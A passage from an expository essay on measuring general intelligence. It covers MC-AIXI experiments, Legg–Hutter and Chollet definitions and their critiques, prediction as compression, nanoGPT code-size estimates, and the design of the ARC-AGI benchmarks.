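| One-dimensional maze | 0.50 | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
| Cheese maze | 1.28 | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
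| Tiger | 1.12 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended Tiger | 3.97 | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.24 | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 0.60 | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a predictable player | 0.25 | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| Kuhn poker | 0.06 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

MC-AIXI matched or beat two other general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on all eight games. Good prediction seems to have mattered more than elaborate planning. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that only compares first actions, the score fell from 3.97 to −0.97 in Extended Tiger and from 0.25 to 0.20 in rock-paper-scissors, but by at most 0.03 in the other games.

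The ninth game, Pacman, has about $10^{60}$ possible states, and the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight.

One mechanism learned all these games, so a compact learner can have some breadth. But the games were tiny and learning was slow: the agent needed five million cycles to master poker with three cards. Veness and colleagues also chose the tree depth, planning horizon and rate of random exploration separately for each game. In theory, AIXI explores whenever it expects the information to be worth more than the reward it gives up, but calculating this was infeasible, so the agent tried random actions while it learned. Veness and colleagues wrote that it would be unrealistic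 to expect the agent to cope with real-world images or sound.

### Estimating universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's intelligence score is incomputable too, but one can estimate it by sampling environments. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) generated random programs in a modified version of BF, an eight-symbol programming language, and used each program as an environment. An agent's score was its average reward over the sampled programs.

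This method needs no explicit weights, because each additional bit halves a random program's probability. It also doesn't require calculating an environment's complexity. An earlier test that calculated complexity had to run more than two trillion programs to find it for a single 15-symbol program.

To make the definition practical, Legg and Veness discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. They ran every test for a fixed number of cycles, with rewards between −100 and 100, because they could not check whether a program would respect the original limit on total reward. They also paired each program with a copy that reversed the sign of every reward, so an agent that acted at random scored zero.

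They compared six agents. In tests of 100,000 cycles, the scores rose in this order:

1. Random chooses every action at random.
2. Freq tracks the average reward of each action and ignores what it observes.
3. Q(0) is a basic form of Q-learning, a standard method that learns how good each action is in each situation.
4. Q(λ) also gives credit for a reward to actions further in the past.
5. HLQ(λ) does the same and adjusts its own learning rate.
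6. MC-AIXI builds a model of the environment and plans.

In shorter tests, all the learning agents scored lower. MC-AIXI also fell in the ranking, while the others kept their order, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn. An agent with more memory and a richer model can therefore do worse than simpler agents when it has little time to learn.

More planning consistently raised MC-AIXI's score, but making its trees deeper than 8 bits didn't noticeably help. Legg and Veness thought greater depth might still help in tests of more than 50,000 cycles.

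The ranking stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape or the order of its outputs. But they tried only one language, BF, so the test doesn't rule out the large reversals that other reference machines can produce in theory.

A high score in such environments may also have little to do with ordinary intelligence. Legg and Veness discuss a related test by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people did no better than simple Q-learning, an algorithm that learns a small table of numbers. They suspect this was because the test's environments contained simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people.

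### Why prediction is compression

A neural network can learn patterns that no short context tree could represent. Adjustable numbers called parameters determine the network's predictions. Training a large language model mostly means adjusting its parameters so that it better predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

Training reduces the network's logarithmic loss, which for each token is $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression technique, can use any such predictor to encode each token in almost exactly that many bits. The length of the compressed file is therefore almost equal to the total loss, so a network that predicts the text better also compresses it better.

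To decompress the file, the receiver needs the same predictor. The sender could include the trained parameters, but this isn't necessary. Both sides can start with the same untrained network and the same training program, and update the network in the same way after each token. The complete message then consists of the training program and the compressed data:

$$\text{length of message} \approx l(\text{training program}) + \sum_{i} -\log_2 p_i$$

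Apart from a constant, this total cannot be less than the Kolmogorov complexity of the data, because the message is a program that produces the data. A learner that predicts better gets closer to this limit.

### Neural networks as approximate universal predictors

Solomonoff induction uses a weighted average over all programs, which nobody can calculate. But one can train a network to imitate it by having it predict the outputs of random programs, each run for a limited time. Grau-Moya and colleagues tried this in 2024.

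The earlier example, in which a 10-bit program predicts a 1 and a 14-bit program predicts a 0, shows why it could work. The shorter program comes up 16 times as often among random programs, so about 16 of every 17 training sequences with that beginning continue with a 1. The prediction with the lowest average loss is therefore Solomonoff's answer, 16/17. The network can learn this answer from the frequencies in its training data without calculating program lengths.

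Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, gives the general result for an agent that predicts how its environment will respond. Let $\xi$ be the ideal weighted mixture of environments and $\rho$ the trained network. The network's average loss $\mathcal{L}$ exceeds that of the mixture by

$$\mathcal{L}(\rho) - \mathcal{L}(\xi) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\xi} \,\|\, P_{\rho})$$

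The right-hand side is a standard measure of how far the network's probabilities $P_{\rho}$ are from the mixture's probabilities $P_{\xi}$. It is zero only if the two agree on everything that can occur in training, so reducing the loss moves the network towards the ideal mixture.

The network's parameters stay fixed after training, but its predictions still adapt to each sequence. The network has to infer from the beginning of the sequence which programs could be producing it. Most of the computation happens during training, and the network can then make predictions quickly.

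*From AGI to ASI* extends this argument to large language models. It cites a 2026 review by Genewein and colleagues for the view that training a large network to predict internet text is a limited form of universal compression that improves with scale. Internet text covers a very broad range of tasks, so a network that compresses all of it has to learn patterns from all of them.

The experiments with random programs don't establish this for language models. People write internet text, so a network trained on it approximates a mixture determined by human writing, which may differ greatly from Solomonoff's. This may make the network more useful, but its usefulness then depends more on the data. We also can't tell from a low loss on text how far the network is from any ideal mixture, because nobody knows the mixture's loss. Suwandi stresses that the equation applies to average loss over the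 whole training distribution, and that a low measured loss on particular data doesn't guarantee a low average.

A fixed network is also limited in what it can achieve. Suwandi proves that if the mixture includes every computable sequence, no single computable predictor can keep its total excess loss bounded as sequences grow longer. Legg similarly proves that no computable predictor learns every computable sequence, so a larger network can learn more sequences but never all of them.

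### Adding planning

AIXI combines a predictor with planning, so *From AGI to ASI* suggests adding explicit planning and decision-making to a trained predictor, including computing time for search during a task. It leaves open how well the software built around language models to turn them into agents does this, and whether models learn to plan implicitly from training with rewards. It takes the theory as some support for the idea that current methods could lead to artificial superintelligence, but calls the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. It also notes that today's models still have trouble learning continually, handling very long contexts and planning reliably.

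An agent may not need separate planning if it can predict the consequences of its actions well enough. Kim and Lee's agent AIQI directly predicts how much reward will follow each action. The total reward over the next $H$ cycles cannot be calculated until those cycles are over, so AIQI inserts past totals into its history only at intervals of at least $H$ cycles and uses a separate predictor for each position within the interval. It then chooses an action just by comparing predictions, which leaves nearly all the difficulty in the predictor.

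Planning with an imperfect predictor can go badly wrong even when the predictor is almost perfect on average. In one of Suwandi's examples, an agent makes a series of yes-or-no choices and then may receive a reward. Every series of choices leads to the reward with probability 1/2, except "no" throughout, which leads to it with probability 1/4. The predictor is right about all the other series but gives "no" throughout a probability of 3/4.

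With 20 choices, there are about a million possible series. If the training data come from random choices, the predictor's one mistake adds less than a millionth of a bit to its average loss per episode, so it would be hard to notice. But a planner looks for the series with the highest predicted reward, so it chooses "no" all 20 times in every episode and earns half of what it would have earned from almost any other series.

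Suwandi also gives a general bound on the total prediction error in an environment $\mu$:

$$2\ln 2\,\bigl(K(\mu) + \kappa\,\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}\bigr)$$

Here $\eta$ is the predictor's excess loss in training, and $\kappa$ is the largest factor by which any situation is more common in the agent's experience than in the training data. The first term arises even for the ideal mixture, because the environment is not known in advance. The second comes from imperfect training.

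If the excess loss is a millionth of a bit and $\kappa$ is 100, the second term inside the brackets is about 105 for an environment with a complexity of 20 bits and about 107,000 for one with a complexity of 30 bits. Suwandi proves that infinitely many computable environments come within a constant factor of this second term, so a better proof cannot remove the exponential growth in general.

Many environments are easier. If the agent cannot yet distinguish its environment from the alternatives, the factor $2^{K(\mu)}$ disappears. Suwandi also shows that planning stays reliable if the agent seldom enters situations that were rare in training. Suppose total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent has a 1% chance of entering a situation that comes up more than 100 times as often as it did in the training data. With the same excess loss of a millionth of a bit, its estimate of a plan's value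 is off by at most about 0.016.

These results concern possible predictors, and Suwandi doesn't claim they explain the behaviour of any trained network. They do show that predicting well on average is not enough for acting well. The training data must also cover the situations a planner is likely to seek out.

### Training code and learned content

AIXI is a learning algorithm, so *From AGI to ASI* recommends comparing it with a network's design and training algorithm together. A trained network already contains what it learned from its data, so it is fairly compared with an AIXI that has seen the same data. This separates the learner from what it learned, and for some neural networks one can measure the size of each.

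The program nanoGPT (2022), made public by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, is a well-documented example. It reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The network's definition and the training procedure are each about 300 lines of code. The sizes in bits below assume 50 characters per line and 16 bits for each parameter and token.

| Component | Amount | Approximate size in bits |
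|---|---|---|
| Training code | 600 lines | 240,000 |
| Parameters | 124 million | 2 billion |
| Training text | 9 billion tokens | 145 billion |

The parameters take up about 8,000 times as much space as the code, and the training text about 600,000 times as much. Training goes through the text about 33 times and takes roughly $2 \times 10^{20}$ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

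Before training, the code contains no knowledge of language. The untrained network gives each of about 50,000 possible tokens roughly the same probability, so its loss is 15.6 bits per token. Training reduces the loss to about 4.1 bits. Since training starts from this same network and uses the same code, the entire improvement depends on the text.

The 600-line count excludes the large software libraries the code relies on, but these mostly exist to make calculations fast and to serve many other purposes. Karpathy's later program llm.c trains the same network without them in about 1,000 lines of C. Even if the learner were ten times its estimated length, it would still be tiny compared with the parameters.

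This is good evidence that a short learning program can acquire a lot of complex content, but much weaker evidence for the small-insight claim. GPT-2 was not broadly capable, and running nearly the same short program with little data or computation produces a poor model. Grok 4's training run used an estimated two million times as many operations as nanoGPT's. Companies don't publish the full training code and data for their leading models, so outsiders can't make the same count for a current system.

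A short program may also contain many separate discoveries. The nanoGPT code combines the transformer network design, a method for adjusting the parameters, a way of splitting text into tokens, and numerical settings people found by experiment. A few hundred lines are enough to write these discoveries down, but the length of the code doesn't show how much work it took to find them.

The theory of universal AI seems to have contributed little to this work. *From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include two founders of the theory, acknowledges that modern AI developments are arguably "not mainly driven by Universal AI theory". It compares the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't provide instructions for building a modern combustion engine. It also says that simply giving brute-force search more computing power fails in nearly every realistic domain, and that breakthroughs came from making the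 search more efficient.

According to *From AGI to ASI*, the amount of computation needed to match AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of 2012, has fallen by a factor of about three per year. Similar gains have occurred in language models. Most of this progress came from many small improvements, and only a few changes were breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer.

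## Chollet's definition: intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

The code of nanoGPT is short, but it needs nine billion tokens of text to learn what GPT-2 knows. Needing this much data would lower a learner's score on Legg and Hutter's measure only where slow learning reduced its reward. François Chollet (2019), who created the programming library Keras and was working at Google at the time, instead defined a system's intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* as the efficiency with which it acquires new skills. His measure accounts for what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it needed, and how far the tasks go beyond its training.

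Chollet objected to measuring skill alone because developers can increase it as much as they like, either by writing the solution into the program, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by adding training data. His example of the second method is a table that stores game situations with a good action for each. In a new situation, it uses the action stored for the most similar one. Since a video game can generate unlimited situations, a large enough table can play any video game well. But the rule for judging similarity never changes, so adding entries doesn't make the table better at handling situations unlike those it has stored.

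He saw the same weakness in OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play in the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players below champion level had found strategies that reliably defeated it.

Legg and Hutter were willing to give a giant lookup table a high score if it performed well in enough environments. Chollet regards such a table as a product of intelligence. In his view, when an engineer works out how to solve a type of puzzle and writes the solution as a program, all the intelligence is in the engineer's thinking and none is in the program.

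### Tasks, systems and skill programs

Chollet's formalism therefore has separate terms for the system that learns and the program it produces. A task presents situations, scores the responses and gives feedback. In chess, a situation is a position on the board and a response is a move. An intelligent system produces a skill program to handle that one task, and the system updates its own state as feedback comes in. For example, the algorithm that trains a neural network to play a game is an intelligent system, and the trained network is a skill program.

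In each step of training:

1. The task generates a situation.
2. The system produces a skill program without having seen the situation.
3. The skill program responds.
4. The task scores the response and returns feedback, which may be incomplete or late.
5. The system and the task update their states.

Chollet calls the resulting sequence of situations, responses and feedback a curriculum. After training, the system produces a final skill program, which responds to a new series of situations without the system's involvement. The program's skill is its average total score in this evaluation.

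The separation between training and evaluation is used to measure what the system has learned so far. A child who takes an intelligence test keeps adapting during the test, and Chollet would model that as further training with blank feedback.

For each task, the evaluator sets a skill threshold, $\theta$, at which a program counts as solving it, and a value, $\omega$, for reaching that threshold. The scope is the set of tasks that have nonzero value and that the system can learn to solve under at least one curriculum. To measure human-like intelligence, the evaluator would give a high value to tasks that matter to people and zero to all others.

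### Difficulty, priors and experience

Chollet measures everything else in bits. He writes $H(s)$ for the Kolmogorov complexity of a string $s$, and $H(s_1 \mid s_2)$ for the length of the shortest program that produces $s_1$ given $s_2$ as input. If $s_2$ is a string of a trillion coin tosses and $s_1$ is its reverse, $H(s_1)$ is about a trillion bits, but $H(s_1 \mid s_2)$ is tiny.

Let $\mathrm{Sol}$ be the shortest program that reaches the threshold in the evaluation, $\mathrm{Train}$ the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations, and $IS_0$ the system before training. The generalisation difficulty of the task for this system is

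$$GD = \frac{H(\mathrm{Sol} \mid \mathrm{Train}, IS_0)}{H(\mathrm{Sol})}$$

Chollet describes difficulty as the fraction of the solution that the training-time program and the initial system "explain", but this formula gives the fraction they leave unexplained. He must have meant the formula, because he adds that a task has zero difficulty if the shortest program for the training situations also passes the evaluation.

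Chollet illustrates difficulty with labelled points on a line. In training, −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if the number is above 0". This rule fails if the evaluation includes −0.1 with the label "true". A longer program succeeds by storing both training points and copying the label of the nearer one, because −0.1 is 0.25 from 0.15 and 0.65 from −0.75. He concludes that preparing for an uncertain future means keeping information that looked useless during training, and that this makes programs longer.

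But the two training points give no reason to prefer the longer program. If −0.1 had been labeled "false", the short rule would have been right. So the task's difficulty depends on which evaluation somebody chose, and a system can handle a difficult task only if its assumptions happen to fit that choice.

A system's priors, in Chollet's sense, are the share of the solution that it contains from the start:

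$$P = \frac{H(\mathrm{Sol}) - H(\mathrm{Sol} \mid IS_0)}{H(\mathrm{Sol})}$$

Its experience is the relevant new information that it receives during training. With $IS_t$ as the system at step $t$ and $d_t$ as the data it gets in that step,

$$E = \frac{1}{H(\mathrm{Sol})} \sum_t \bigl[ H(\mathrm{Sol} \mid IS_t) - H(\mathrm{Sol} \mid IS_t, d_t) \bigr]$$

Noise in the data does not count as experience, and neither does information the system has already absorbed. Suppose a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first 10 steps of a curriculum, and a slow learner needs 100 steps. Only the first 10 steps count as experience for the fast learner, while all 100 count for the slow one.

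### The full formula

The intelligence of a system is then

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\mathrm{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p(C)\, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

The sum covers only the curricula $C$ under which the system reaches the threshold, each weighted by its probability $p(C)$. A system that succeeds half the time therefore loses part of its score. Roughly, each task contributes skill times difficulty, divided by priors plus experience. Chollet also gives a version that replaces the threshold with the highest skill the system can reach.

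In a hypothetical example with one task, the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, skill and value are fixed at 1, and training always succeeds.

| System | Priors | Experience | Difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Answer built in | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fast learner starts with 200 bits of the solution and receives another 300 in training. The slow learner starts with the same 200 but needs 800 in training, because it needs much of the information repeated several times. The third system has the whole solution in its code, so it has nothing left to generalise and scores zero despite its perfect skill.

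The fast learner can manage with 500 bits of a 1,000-bit solution because it doesn't have to find the shortest solution. Any program that reaches the threshold will do, and a longer one may have little in common with the shortest. If a system that uses no random numbers does find the shortest solution, all 1,000 bits must have come from its initial state or its data. Chollet does not state this, but his formulas then imply that priors and experience add up to at least about 1, apart from a few bits of overhead per training step, so the score can barely exceed the difficulty.

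*ARC-AGI Series*, a page by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's puzzle benchmarks, reduces the definition to how quickly one can learn new skills. This leaves out priors and difficulty. Without them, a system with the answer built in would rank highest, because it needs no time to learn.

### Core Knowledge

To compare a machine with people, one has to know what people start with. Chollet relies on the theory of Core Knowledge from developmental psychology, which describes four systems of innate assumptions:

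- **Objects:** things hold together, continue to exist, and affect each other only by contact.
- **Agents:** some things have goals and pursue them efficiently.
- **Number:** small quantities can be compared, added and subtracted.
- **Geometry:** things have distances and directions, and can be inside or outside one another.

Gurevich (2024) notes in *On a measure of intelligence* that the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler thought there might be a fifth system, for social partners. Chollet acknowledges that psychologists have not settled the exact list. He expects it to be short, with most of the systems shared with other primates, because evolution passes very little information into genes and can only record facts about the environment that stay the same for a long time.

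Chollet counts such knowledge against a system because a developer could otherwise raise its score by adding facts about the test. Yet he also says that people's ability to learn comes from innate priors, and in his formula priors lower the score twice. Suppose the fast learner also knew another 200 bits of the solution, which training would not have supplied. Its priors would rise from 0.2 to 0.4 and the difficulty would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, so its score would drop from 0.8 to about 0.29. In practice, Chollet's solution is to compare only systems with similar priors and to count the one that needs less experience to reach the same skill as more intelligent.

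Chollet puts assumptions about how to learn in a separate category, which he calls meta-learning priors. People may, for example, be born expecting that the world consists of parts within parts, or that causes precede effects. He writes that these priors "*are* intelligence", so a test should not correct for them.

A compact core would belong among these meta-learning priors, but the definition does not constrain its size, because the complexity of the system itself, $H(IS_0)$, does not appear in the formula. A 1,000-bit learner and a billion-bit learner get the same score if they learn equally well and contain equally little of the solutions. Chollet points out that irrelevant knowledge barely lowers a system's score. The score therefore cannot be used to tell whether general intelligence consists of one short procedure or thousands of separate tricks for learning.

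The formula also can't separate the two kinds of prior. $P$ includes every bit in the initial system that helps to describe the solution, whether a fact or a learning strategy. Chollet admits that the boundary between the two is subjective, and that the brain's navigation machinery could count as either.

For a trained language model, the classification depends on how the task is defined. If the task is to predict internet text, the training code is the learner and the parameters are part of the skill program. If the task is a new puzzle that the model must learn from a few examples in its input, the parameters belong to the initial system, and anything in them that helps with the puzzle counts as a prior.

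### What the formula leaves unmeasured

Nobody can compute the score, because every term contains Kolmogorov complexities. Approximating $H$ from above does not help much, because Chollet's measures subtract one complexity from another or divide one by another. If both complexities may be too high, their difference or ratio may be too high or too low.

Gurevich, a logician and computer scientist, adds that no computable function stays within a fixed distance of $H$ for all strings. If one did, subtracting that distance from the function would give a computable lower bound on complexity that rises without limit. A short program could then search for the first string with a bound above a billion bits and print it. This is a contradiction, because no short program can print a string whose complexity is above a billion bits.

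Gurevich's main objection is that a task's difficulty can depend heavily on the choice of reference machine. Chollet repeats the usual claim that changing the machine changes complexity by at most a constant, but difficulty is a ratio of two complexities, and adding a constant to both can change the ratio completely. In Gurevich's example, the numerator is 1 bit and the denominator is 100 bits, so the difficulty is 0.01. In a language where every complexity is a million bits higher, the same task has a difficulty of almost 1.

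The overall score also changes. If every complexity in the 1,000-bit example rises by 10,000 bits, the fast learner's score goes from 0.8 to 20.8 and the slow learner's from 0.4 to 10.4. The system with the built-in answer goes from 0 to 10, close to the slow learner's score. Gurevich agrees that one could in principle choose a language with as little built-in information as possible. But the numbers would then depend on that choice, most of all for tasks with short solutions.

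Another reason Gurevich finds the mathematics unconvincing is that Chollet proves no theorems with it. Legg and Hutter's score has a known maximiser, AIXI, whose properties people can study, but Chollet does not derive an ideal system from his formula that could be examined for compactness. Gurevich thinks Chollet uses the theory of Kolmogorov complexity only as inspiration, and that the approach would lose little without it.

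He also doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence comes down to efficient learning, though he thinks it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, told him that anyone proposing such a model needs to say which real-world phenomenon it describes, and asked which one Chollet's describes. Chollet had said he was not trying to give the one true definition. He wanted a formula that would direct researchers towards systems that adapt, and suggested optimising a computable approximation of it.

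The formula also has no term for computing cost. Chollet lists several kinds of efficiency that one could add:

- the computation that the system needs to produce a skill program
- the computation that the skill program needs to run
- the time that the system takes to produce a skill program
- the energy that learning or acting consumes
- the risk that the system runs while gathering experience

Chollet left them out because he thought using information efficiently was the most useful goal for AI research at the time. He adds that it is often a proxy for saving energy and avoiding risk, since a system that needs less experience uses less energy and faces less danger gathering it.

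Efficiency in Chollet's sense is a poor proxy for saving computation. A system can often learn from less data by searching through more hypotheses, as AIXItl does, and Chollet's measure doesn't count the computation this search requires. Legg and Hutter's definition also leaves out computation, so neither definition distinguishes a core that would be useful in practice from one that would take far too long to learn even a card game.

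### Would a Solomonoff-style learner score well?

One possible learner runs every program of up to $l$ bits for up to $t$ steps and takes a vote among those that fit the training data, with shorter programs weighing more. Unlike full Solomonoff induction, this learner is computable. Its code is short and contains almost nothing about any particular task, so its priors are close to zero. It stores all its data, so it never needs to see the same information twice. Its priors plus experience should therefore be about as low as possible. Its running time is enormous, but Chollet's definition does not count running time.

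Chollet seems to rule out such a learner when he writes that intelligence "is not curve-fitting". He argues that a system that merely produces the simplest program consistent with its data can do well only on tasks of zero difficulty. This is true of a system that outputs only the shortest program, but a Solomonoff-style learner keeps all the programs that fit and gives shorter ones more weight, so its prediction can differ from the shortest program's. Suppose one 10-bit program and twenty 14-bit programs fit the training data. The 10-bit program has 16 times the weight of each 14-bit program, but if the 14-bit programs all agree on a different answer, their combined weight exceeds its weight by 20 to 16.

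In many cases, however, the shortest program would carry the most weight. With Chollet's two points on a line, that would probably be a simple rule such as "above 0", and the learner would get −0.1 wrong. It could not correct itself, because the evaluation phase gives no feedback. Whether the learner passes a difficult evaluation depends on its prior. On a reference machine where useful assumptions about objects and space have short programs, it would often generalise as people do, but on another machine it would not.

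So the definition does not exclude a Solomonoff-style learner. Such a learner would score highly if its prior suited the tasks in the scope, even if it took billions of years to produce its first skill program. Its core would be short to write but would need a great deal of computation to run.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, presents a practical relative of this learner called AlexNot, which attempts Chollet's puzzles without neural networks. It looks for the programs that best compress a puzzle's examples and keeps a whole distribution of answers. Case and Danger title one section "Compression Is Not All You Need", and AlexNot also uses an evolutionary search that varies promising candidates, guided by pattern-matchers based on Core Knowledge. Because it does not go through all programs, it can solve a modest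 share of the puzzles with about 30 seconds of processor time for each.

### Is human intelligence general?

Chollet's strongest argument against a universal core is that human intelligence, in his view, is broad but specialised. If universal intelligence existed and the human brain implemented it, he writes, AI would be a problem with one solution, and reverse-engineering the brain might be the quickest way to find it.

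Chollet compares human intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to do well at swimming and sit-ups, so one could calculate a general fitness factor, as psychologists calculate a general factor from intelligence tests. Yet the fittest person could not survive on the surface of Venus or in the open ocean. Human bodies evolved on the African savanna and can also climb mountains and play basketball, but they are unfit for nearly all of the universe. Chollet believes that human thinking is similarly unfit for most conceivable tasks.

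Some of his evidence comes from the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest round trip through a set of points. With few points on a flat map, people quickly find nearly optimal routes, probably because they can use abilities that evolved for navigation. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than one of the simplest possible rules, always going to the farthest remaining point. People are also good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and almost unable to do it in four.

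Chollet also cites the no-free-lunch theorem, though he notes that it weights all possible problems equally, while the problems in our universe are a special selection. He concludes that we have to choose a scope before we can build or measure intelligence, and that AI is therefore not "a single one-time riddle to be solved". He explicitly rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure every agent on one absolute scale.

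The evidence supports the conclusion that human intelligence is not universal, but it is weaker evidence against a compact core, because a mechanism can be small without being universal. Evolution might have produced one short learning procedure that works for everything people care about but fails on four-dimensional problems. The small-insight claim requires only broad practical capability. Chollet's examples suggest, though, that at least some human ability comes from special-purpose machinery, such as the brain's circuits for two-dimensional navigation.

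In *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, Gangloff and Hůla (2026) object to making people the standard. They point out that general intelligence need not resemble human intelligence, and could exceed it in ways that a test built around people would not measure. They add that Chollet's puzzles follow human visual conventions, such as treating connected cells of one colour as an object, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with those conventions.

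They tested learning in Sudoku-like puzzles on 6 × 6 grids. Each puzzle combined fixed basic rules with two to four others from a pool of 49. A small neural network, trained on many combinations, learned which rules applied either from a symbolic description or from two solved puzzles. When the rules were familiar but the combination was new, it solved 99% of the puzzles with the description and 95% with the examples. On new rules whose components had never occurred together in training, the network did worse with the description than with no information at all, but the examples still helped.

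The same network could therefore generalise almost perfectly in one respect and fail in another. Chollet's generalisation difficulty combines all kinds of novelty into a single fraction, so two tasks with the same difficulty could be very different for a given learner.

### Chollet's views since 2019

Since 2019, Chollet has sounded more as if he expects a compact core. In a 2024 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, he described general intelligence as the ability to master any problem quickly from very little data. He said that people are born with extremely little knowledge of the world, and that collecting ever more skills does not produce generality because there are infinitely many possible skills. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that the human mind is highly specialised. But he also said that reasoning needs building blocks, and that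 knowledge and memory are "tremendously important".

According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet predicted in a 2025 talk that the field would move from scaling up models to building systems that work out solutions to new problems themselves, much as human programmers do. His research lab, Ndea, aims to replace neural networks with short symbolic programs.

In a March 2026 interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, Chollet reportedly said that the code of an artificial general intelligence might have fewer than 10,000 lines and would work on a large knowledge base. This is according to Summify's *François Chollet*, an AI-generated summary of the video. Y Combinator's own list of chapters confirms that the interview covered the question but doesn't give his answer, so the figure is less certain than his published statements.

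At 50 characters per line and eight bits per character, 10,000 lines come to about 4 million bits. That is far fewer than the 2 billion bits in GPT-2's parameters, but about 17 times the length of nanoGPT's training code. So the length of its code would not distinguish Chollet's system from today's neural networks, which also have short learning programs. According to Summify, he expects his system to be more efficient, needing much less training data, costing less to run and generalising better.

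The figure is compatible with the 2019 definition, which distinguishes the learning system from what it produces and does not limit the size of either. It fits less well with Chollet's remarks about the riddle. Summify describes Ndea as a laboratory looking for the fundamental principles of intelligence, and such a laboratory seems to expect only a few of them. Chollet could reply that these principles are for learning human-relevant tasks and need not work for every conceivable task.

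His view of simplicity also seems to have changed. In 2019 he argued that the shortest program that handles past situations tends to discard information needed later. Ndea looks for the shortest symbolic model that explains the data, on the principle that this model is the most likely to generalise. The two positions are compatible if the first is about compressing behaviour and the second is about compressing a model of the world. For example, a child who has learned only the simplest way to get sweets is badly prepared for adult life, but a short and accurate theory of how things work would remain useful.

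Some readers infer from Chollet's position that a breakthrough could come suddenly. After the 2024 interview, toby, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, wondered whether the world might already have enough computing power and data for superhuman AI and be just "waiting on that one clever idea". Other people who doubt that scaling is enough have a similar view of intelligence. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that they all believe in "some fundamental primitive of intelligence" that evolution gave to people and that current training methods cannot recreate.

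Chollet seems less confident. According to Summify, he puts the chance that Ndea's approach will succeed at about 10 to 15%. If a general system needs a large knowledge base as well as a short program, the right idea would not make the system broadly capable until it had acquired that knowledge.

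## What the ARC-AGI results show about small and large systems

Chollet published his formula with a set of puzzles that test the same ability in practice, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI. Researchers have tested both networks with fewer than 100,000 parameters and leading language models on these puzzles, so the results allow a rough comparison between compact learners and systems with much more learned content.

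A task in the original version consists of two or three pairs of coloured grids and one unpaired grid. The system has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to the unpaired grid. It has two attempts, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. In a task that Liao and Gu (2025) call "Color the Boxes" in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, light blue lines divide the grid into boxes. In the solution, the corner boxes stay black, while the middle box turns magenta, the top box red, the bottom box blue, the right box green and the left box yellow.

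### From static puzzles to games

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the three versions differ:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Format | Grids of up to 30 × 30 cells in 10 colours | Same | Games on a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours |
| Information given | A few solved examples | A few solved examples | No instructions and no stated goal |
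| Usual time for a person | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | A few minutes, 20 at most |

Version 2 requires longer reasoning, such as applying several rules in sequence or working out what a symbol stands for. Version 3 consists of games in which the player sees a picture, chooses one of a few actions and sees what changes. The player must discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and the later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

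The designers wanted every game to be new, and they checked this in a way that resembles measuring Kolmogorov complexity. They rejected a pair of games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. This test is lenient, because even two identical games would only just fail it.

### Which parts of the formula the scores reflect

Chollet's formula combines skill, difficulty, priors and experience. ARC-AGI measures skill directly, as the share of tasks a system solves. Versions 1 and 2 hold experience of each task roughly fixed by giving every system the same few examples. Version 3 measures experience by counting the actions a player needs to complete each level and comparing that number with human testers' results.

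The foundation presents this action count as a single measure of data, time, computation and risk. But the count excludes reasoning and tool calls inside the system, so computing for an hour before each move does not lower a system's score.

Priors are harder to control. The designers make tasks that require only Core Knowledge, such as objects and basic geometry, so that nobody needs language or culture to solve them. This does not limit what a system already knows, so a model that has trained on a million similar puzzles gets the same score for the same answers as a model that has never seen one. Nobody calculates generalisation difficulty. The designers try to keep it high by making the tasks unlike one another, and check with human testers that people can solve them. ARC Prize publishes the cost of each run but does not include it in the score.

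### CompressARC: learning from a single puzzle

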